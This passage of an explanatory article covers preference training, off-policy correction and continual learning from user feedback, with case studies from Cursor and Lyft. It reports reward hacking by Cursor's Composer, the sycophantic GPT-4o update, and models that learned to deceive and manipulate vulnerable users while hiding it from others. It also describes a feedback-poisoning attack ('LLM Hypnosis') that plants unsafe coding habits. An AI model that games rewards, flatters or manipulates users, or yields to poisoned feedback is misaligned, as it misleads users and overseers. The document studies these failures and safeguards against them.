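where H is the maximum number of tokens in an answer and KL_old is the average divergence per token on that task. A divergence of 0.0001 limits the change to 7 points for 100-token answers but only to 22 points for 1,000-token answers. GRPO's usual KL penalty applies only to prompts from the current task, and in their tests it slowed learning without reliably reducing forgetting. Their own method finds the network weights that moved most during earlier tasks and penalises later changes to them, so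 it doesn't need the old data.

### Preference training on fixed pairs

Developers can also train on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, minimises

−log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ] )

where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the rejected one and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

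The formula relies on the previous section's result that, under the best KL-penalised policy, every answer to a prompt has the same penalised return. An answer's reward therefore equals β · log(π/π_ref) plus a constant for that prompt, and the constant cancels when two answers to the prompt are compared. This lets developers train directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model or new answers.

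The loss depends only on how much the probability of the preferred answer has changed relative to that of the rejected one, so it can fall even as the preferred answer becomes less likely. With β = 0.1, the loss starts at 0.69. It falls to 0.52 if the preferred answer drops to half its original probability and the rejected answer drops to a hundredth of its own. The lost probability has to go to other answers, which the log doesn't cover.

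In 2024, Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that online methods, which generate and compare new answers during training, clearly outperformed offline ones. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data explained the gap by itself, and larger models didn't close it. Models trained offline were better than those trained online at telling which of two answers was preferable, but worse at writing good answers. Tajwar and colleagues reported the same year that on-policy sampling and explicitly lowering the probability of bad answers both helped.

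Training a model to make bad answers less likely doesn't seem to prevent forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues tested SimPO, a relative of DPO, on pairs of good and bad answers that other models had written, and the trained model forgot roughly as much as it did with supervised fine-tuning. When they trained a model only on correct answers it had just generated, with no negative examples, it retained roughly as much as it did with GRPO.

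In 2025, Lanchantin and colleagues compared offline, semi-online and online DPO on mathematics and instruction following. The semi-online version generates answers with a copy of the model that it updates only periodically. Semi-online DPO performed about as well as online DPO and GRPO, and all three did much better than offline DPO. Like Chen and colleagues' result with new answers for each pass, this suggests that slightly old data is usually good enough.

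### Adding a teacher's solutions to reinforcement learning

Outside data can help a model learn to solve problems on which its own attempts all fail. If all eight of the coding assistant's attempts at a bug fail, every reward is 0, so every GRPO advantage is also 0 and the model learns nothing from them. This will happen in 92% of groups if the assistant succeeds 1% of the time, and in every group if it never succeeds, however long it trains on-policy.

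Suppose the developers replace one failed attempt with an engineer's working fix. The fix has an advantage of 2.65 and each remaining failure has −0.38, so the model can learn from them. But nobody knows how likely the engineer was to write that fix, so the developers can't calculate its importance weight.

LUFFY, which Yan and colleagues introduced in 2025, handles this by treating the teacher's probability as 1. Each teacher token's ratio is then just π, the student's own probability for it. This would give a token with a probability of 0.5 a push 50 times as strong as one with a probability of 0.01, although the unfamiliar tokens are the ones the student most needs to learn. LUFFY therefore replaces π with

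f(π) = π / (π + 0.1)

The push on a token is then proportional to 0.1π/(π + 0.1)², which is 0.14 for the common token and 0.08 for the rare one. This weighting deliberately gives up an unbiased correction to help the student learn unfamiliar steps. The student still learns from its own attempts in the usual way.

Yan and colleagues trained models with LUFFY on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. They report an average gain of more than six points over earlier reinforcement-learning methods on six mathematics benchmarks. LUFFY also trained weaker models in cases where purely on-policy learning failed completely. These results come from LUFFY's own developers and involve problems where a program can check the final answer. If nobody can check a teacher's solution, giving it a reward of 1 could teach the student the teacher's mistakes.

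Developers can also train a model on the teacher's text first and then use reinforcement learning. Piskorz and colleagues trained their distilled students for 300 more updates with reinforcement learning on a harder version of Countdown. Students that had trained on their own text started ahead, but the best final results came from students that had trained on the teacher's text and started with almost no correct answers.

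## Learning from users after release

Engineers and stronger models can show the coding assistant how to fix a bug, but only its users know whether it solved their problem. After release, their reactions accumulate every day as they keep or undo edits, repeat requests in sharper words, or give up. Developers can train on the record of these reactions, but each update changes the assistant's policy, so the existing data then comes from an older one.

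### One cycle of real-time training

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on such reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), describe a cycle with six steps:

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights, to users.
2. The editor logs what users do next, over billions of tokens of interaction.
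3. Cursor turns those reactions into rewards.
4. The trainer updates all the model's weights.
5. The new checkpoint runs through a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench.
6. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor releases the checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

This takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints a day. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the simulated coding sessions where most of Composer's training still happens. A simulator can reproduce a computer quite faithfully, but reproducing the person who reads the code and objects to it is much harder. Training on real sessions removes the error that comes from simulating that person.

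Cursor tested the method on an earlier version, Composer 1.5, by comparing checkpoints on live traffic. Edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Cursor reported these figures itself, without starting rates or margins of error. The first two also measure the kind of user reaction that the training rewards, so they are better evidence that the training loop works as designed than that the code improved.

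### Why Cursor pays for speed

Cursor first used this approach on Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The user accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), explain the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept with probability p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

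0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The best policy therefore shows a suggestion only when its probability of acceptance is above 25%. The model doesn't have to output that probability, because it can learn from the reward alone when to show nothing.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), with the benefit that they were interrupted less often. If they had accepted 30% of the old suggestions, the number they rejected would have fallen by about 30%.

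After a single update, the logged data comes from the previous version of the model. Importance weights could correct for this mismatch, but they would add noise to a weak signal, and Cursor needs large batches to see any progress even with on-policy data. It therefore releases the new version and collects a new log. For Tab, this took 1.5 to 2 hours per round.

Fresh data also shows when a change has gone far enough. If users of the coding assistant dislike its long explanations, training on an old log will keep shortening them, whereas a new log would contain complaints about missing explanations if the cuts go too far. Jackson and colleagues give this as a reason to stay on-policy with Composer too, since off-policy training makes a behaviour more likely to overshoot.

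But a fast training loop can learn only from feedback that arrives quickly. Composer's users usually respond within an hour. If an edit causes a bug that appears two days later, Cursor could have released nine more checkpoints by then, and would probably have logged the edit as a success. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result.

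### Lyft's matching system

The ride-hailing company Lyft updates its policy faster still. Behdin and colleagues describe its 2021 system as the first documented ride-matching algorithm to keep learning after deployment. The system assigns a driver to each rider and uses the outcome to revise its value estimates in real time. They report that it let drivers complete millions of additional rides a year and increased annual revenue by over $30 million.

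Ordinary A/B tests work badly here. If Lyft used the new policy for half its riders and the old one for the rest, both would draw on the same drivers, and a good match under one policy could leave too few drivers for the other. Before releasing the system worldwide, Lyft instead ran switchback experiments, which alternate between the policies over time. Each policy is then used across the whole market for a while, although the drivers start each period wherever the previous policy left them.

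Lyft also had to convince its own staff. Its researchers wrote that an algorithm that can update itself is difficult to trust.

### Gaps in Composer's reward

Composer twice learned to exploit how Cursor computed rewards from its logs. At first, Cursor discarded every example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty.

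In policy gradient training, discarding examples acts as a reward for whatever they contain. Suppose the coding assistant faces a task that it always fails, making a proper attempt 95% of the time and a broken call 5% of the time, and the broken calls are discarded. Each failed attempt lowers the probability of a proper attempt. Since the two probabilities must add up to 1, the broken call becomes more likely with each update. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples.

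The second flaw came from a reward that depended partly on the edits Composer made. Composer could lose reward for a bad edit but not for a clarifying question, so it learned to ask questions when an edit looked risky. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never pushed the model back towards editing, and without a fix the editing rate would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the decline in its monitoring and changed the reward.

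The same incentive improved Tab, which should stay silent when its suggestion would probably fail. But a user who asked Composer for a fix still needs one. Rewarding a question based on the outcome of the whole session would remove the loophole, though it would also lengthen the horizon and make the signal noisier.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training but also harder to get away with. Real users complain when a model cheats, whereas a simulator records a higher score, so each hack in live training serves as a bug report. The argument holds for failures that users notice and that are reflected in the reward. In both of Composer's cases, the reward did not account for the behaviour that users would have objected to, and engineers had to find the omission. Cursor also watches for odd habits during simulated training, where it has seen the model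 write long chains of reasoning into code comments or stop using every tool except the terminal.

### Users who say nothing and users who leave

Most users never rate an answer, and those who do aren't typical. Suppose 70% of the coding assistant's users are satisfied, 2% of the satisfied ones click thumbs-up, and 10% of the dissatisfied ones click thumbs-down. A thousand sessions then produce 14 positive and 30 negative ratings, an approval rate of 32%. Now suppose an update makes the assistant's mistakes harder to spot. Satisfaction falls to 65%, but only 4% of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down. A thousand sessions now produce 13 positive and 14 negative ratings, and the approval rate rises to 48%.

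Learning from written replies doesn't avoid this. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) started with about 20,000 real conversations but had to leave out roughly 6,000 because the user never replied to the first answer. Presumably some of those users had got what they wanted and others had given up.

Developers can survey a random sample of users, then give more weight to answers from the kinds of users who seldom respond. This is importance weighting with the probability of responding in place of the propensity. Hidden confounding can still bias the result if unrecorded factors affect who responds, and a survey can't reach people who have stopped using the product.

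Those departures can look like progress because they can raise overall approval without anyone being better served. For example, if 40% of 500 beginners and 80% of 500 experts approve of the assistant, overall approval is 60%. If half the beginners leave and approval within each group stays the same, overall approval rises to 67%. Training on data from the remaining users would then fit the assistant more closely to experts, and more beginners might leave.

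The users who stay also change. Behdin and colleagues give the example of a recommendation system that keeps suggesting certain content until people's tastes shift towards it. Similarly, if the coding assistant rarely asks questions, regular users may learn to write very detailed requests, and questions will then look unnecessary in the log.

Developers can detect both effects by keeping a randomly chosen group on an old version for several months, as long as they count the people who leave. But that group gets a worse product if the updates are good, and the results come far too late to block a checkpoint released today. Short switchback tests give results sooner but miss habits that take months to form.

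### Approval mistaken for quality

Even if every user responded, some might approve of answers that are bad for them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said in May that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

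The model had done well in offline tests and in an A/B test with a small share of users, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the favourable results. The A/B test could not have shown whether the testers were right, because it measured the same kind of approval, from the same people, that the training had rewarded.

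In a 2024 experiment, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive those users for better ratings. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise them and behaved normally with everyone else. This suggests that the problem can be harder to see than general flattery. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations from such a system would have a 13% chance of seeing no vulnerable user.

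One safeguard is to judge checkpoints by outcomes that flattering users can't improve, such as whether the code still passes its tests a week later. Another is to test separately for sycophancy and manipulation and block a release if the results are bad, as OpenAI afterwards said it would do. Such tests cover only behaviour that someone has thought of. In the 2024 experiment, extra safety training and screening the training data with a second model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

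### Poisoned feedback

Some users may give misleading feedback on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes an attack that needs only the ability to write prompts and rate answers. The attacker writes a prompt that sometimes produces an unwanted answer, then rewards that answer when it appears. For example, an attacker could tell the coding assistant to choose at random between a safe and an unsafe way to store passwords, then click thumbs-up only for the unsafe one.

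The attack can affect prompts that don't contain the strange instruction, because the update changes weights that the network uses for all prompts. The researchers found that the behaviour later appeared in ordinary contexts. A few hundred examples had a measurable effect, which persisted when the researchers mixed in honest feedback. Fresh on-policy data does not protect against this attack, because the model itself wrote the answers that the attacker praised.

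Developers can limit how much any one account contributes. If an attack needs 300 ratings and each account counts for at most five, the attacker needs 60 accounts, which makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it. Developers can also discard ratings from conversations in which the user dictated the answer. But many honest users do this too, for instance when they paste in their company's coding rules, so a strict filter would also discard useful feedback.

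### Learning from written replies

A thumbs-down tells the trainer that an answer was bad, but a reply such as "you should have checked the file first" also explains what to change. Kleine Buening and colleagues use such replies without turning them into a score. Given the conversation x, the model's answer y and the user's next message o, they ask how likely the model would have been to write each token if it had known o in advance:

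A_t = log π(y_t | x, o, y_<t) − log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

In one example, a user asks for YES or NO, gets a full sentence, and complains. If seeing the complaint reduces the model's probability for the token after "YES" from 0.5 to 0.05, that token has an advantage of −2.3, and training makes it less likely. When the user's next message is unrelated, such as a sum to work out, the advantages are close to zero. This method is on-policy distillation in which the model that has seen the user's next message is the teacher for the same model without it.

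They tested the method, SDPO, on about 14,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, so the data were off-policy for the models in training. The propensities needed to correct for this weren't available, so the researchers accepted the bias. Qwen3-8B still improved on all five measures, though by less than three points on each. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general answer quality, but lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and coding prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same logged answers cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9% to 18.9%, which is a strong argument against simply imitating the log.

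A user's reply can mix corrections that any good answer must satisfy with preferences that apply only in some cases. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) separates the two and ignores other feedback. If a user writes "that function doesn't exist, and use British spelling", only the first part should change the assistant's default behaviour. The paper's method, SLIFT, trains one small add-on network for corrections and another that determines whether an answer needs further refinement. The second network's training data must include examples where no change is needed. Without them, the score on a test of following instructions fell from 69.7% to 57.6%.

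*Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) addresses feedback that contradicts a model's predictions. Such feedback may contain something the model needs to learn or may be wrong, and the model can't reliably tell which. The paper's system, UNO, turns feedback into rules and compares them with the rules the model would have predicted without it. If the two are close, UNO trains on the feedback directly. Otherwise, it trains a critic that suggests revisions to a draft, so doubtful feedback never changes the model that writes the answer. With the critic, responses take 1.5 to 1.8 times as long on average.

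*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on live replies while the model continues to serve requests. A second model rates each answer as good, bad or neutral based on what happened next. It also extracts a short hint, which OpenClaw-RL uses much as SDPO uses the whole reply. The table shows the results reported in The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"*. Dong and colleagues' Online Experiential Learning instead has the model write general lessons from its attempts, then trains those lessons into its weights.

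| Method | Learned from | Before | After | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDPO | Real conversations, selected for feedback | 49.3% | 51.9% | 50.7% with unselected conversations |
| UNO | Simulated users | 64.3 | 66.9 | 64.3 with retrieval of similar past sessions |
| SLIFT | Simulated users | 49.2 | 55.9 | 49.6 with SDPO |
| OpenClaw-RL | Simulated student | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.25 with ratings alone |
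| Online Experiential Learning | Frozen Lake, a text game | 7.3% | 31.1% | 22.7% with a larger model's lessons |

The scores use different scales, so only scores in the same row are comparable. The first three rows use Qwen3-8B, and the UNO row averages four groups of tasks.

The largest gains came from simulations, which probably make these methods look better than they are. Li and colleagues had a model judge whether feedback was relevant, specific and possible to act on. The model rated the feedback fully usable in 97.0% of the simulated tasks but in only 50.4% of the real ones, and the gap remained after they matched the kinds of task. Their method improved one model's win rate on held-out real requests by only about one percentage point. UNO also beat the methods it was compared with on real logs, but the comparison did not include SDPO.

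The simulated student in the OpenClaw-RL test used the assistant for homework and didn't want anyone to notice, so the higher score partly reflects better-disguised AI writing. A method that learns what its user wants will learn to disguise AI writing if the user wants that. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their own method can't by itself distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

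In the Frozen Lake test, lessons from a model's own attempts worked better than lessons from a larger model. Dong and colleagues suggest that the larger model's strategies may be too difficult for the smaller one. In Sokoban, another puzzle game, training on lessons raised a model's success rate from 7.5% to 21.4%, while training on the raw record of play raised it only to 7.8%. In these games, the model gets exact feedback on what each move did, which users seldom provide.

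### Should a released system stop learning?

Behdin and colleagues argue that an AI system shouldn't stop learning after release if it still receives a trustworthy reward and its environment is too complex for it to find the best policy with the resources it has. They list four reasons why a policy goes out of date under these conditions: the system changes its own environment, the environment changes for other reasons, people change the goals, and situations arise that training never covered. A system that stops learning gives up whatever reward it could have gained by adapting.

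They accept that periodic retraining is also a form of learning, and object mainly that people decide when it happens. The performance lost between retrainings depends on how fast conditions change. If a frozen assistant's success rate falls by one point a month and retraining restores it, the average loss is three points with retraining every six months and half a point with monthly retraining. Updating every five hours would recover nearly all of that half-point, but the gain may not justify the extra risk. By the same calculation, constant updates are the better choice in a market like Lyft's, where demand changes by the hour.

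Their case studies don't settle the matter. Tab's published figures compare a new model with its predecessor, so we can't use them to separate the benefit of frequent updates from the benefit of a better reward. Cursor's engineers, rather than the model, also decide what to reward and whether to release a new model, which makes the process look like very fast periodic retraining.

Others expect models to adapt without changing their weights. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, presents their argument before disputing it. New employees often need six months to become useful, but a long enough context window could hold all six months of a model's work. If models also get better at learning within a session, developers won't need to train that experience into the weights. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, has similarly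 argued that scaling current systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

Patel replies that a stored context can't keep growing as a model learns from more users, and that compressing experience into weights helps a model generalise. He also thinks the laboratories waste their most valuable data, because deployment shows what people use the model for and where it fails. Many skills, such as running a business or winning a court case, can't be practised thousands of times in a simulator.

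The experiments offer some support both for putting information in the context and for training it into the weights. Dong and colleagues found that adding lessons to the context helped until the context filled up, and that training the lessons into the weights then raised the Frozen Lake success rate from 23.8% to 31.1%. But they capped the lessons at about 8,000 tokens, far below the million or more that some current models accept. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' simulated personalisation test, SDPO needed a few hundred interactions to match or exceed a model that had the user's preferences written in its prompt.

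In Li and colleagues' comparison, four external memory systems and two retrieval methods all scored below the unmodified model. Ordinary fine-tuning and DPO also did poorly. The choice of what to learn from each message seems to have mattered more than where the system stored it. The survey by Hou and colleagues describes memory, reusable skills and rules for interaction as places where a system can accumulate abilities, in addition to its weights. A developer can combine them. For example, a system can store a user's spelling preference in a note, but it probably needs training to judge better when to ask questions.

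### Testing a model that changes every day

According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (January 2026), the weights of leading models stay frozen after release. Claude's memory of earlier chats, for example, comes from a separate database that the model consults. Freezing the weights lets developers test one fixed set before millions of people use it. Users' ratings can still shape the next version, as OpenAI's account of GPT-4o shows. Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026.

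Cursor checks each new checkpoint automatically. Its benchmark, CursorBench, uses real tasks from the company's engineers, with a median of 181 changed lines, and Cursor keeps replacing it with harder versions. A test like this catches sudden failures better than gradual ones. With 500 tasks and a 60% success rate, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of about three points, so a loss of half a point would go unnoticed. Twenty such losses, which could happen in just over four days, would add up to ten points. Developers should compare each checkpoint with a fixed reference version as well as with the previous checkpoint.

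Behdin and colleagues recommend monitoring performance and safety limits continuously and keeping a fallback policy ready. Rolling back to it works well for a drop in quality that shows up within hours, but it can't restore files that a bad checkpoint has deleted.

Careful testing by people takes much longer than the five hours between Cursor's checkpoints. If outside experts spent two weeks looking for dangerous behaviour, Cursor could release 67 more checkpoints before they finished. A developer could keep most users on the last thoroughly tested version and send new checkpoints to a small share of traffic. But most of the logged data would then come from an old policy, which would bring back the staleness that Cursor tries to avoid.

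Another option is to limit how far the updated model may drift from the tested version, as measured by the KL divergence between their policies. This restrains the average change but can still allow a large increase in the probability of a rare action. If the probability of deleting a user's files rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the divergence for that decision is about 0.006, roughly the same as when an even choice between two variable names shifts to 55–45.
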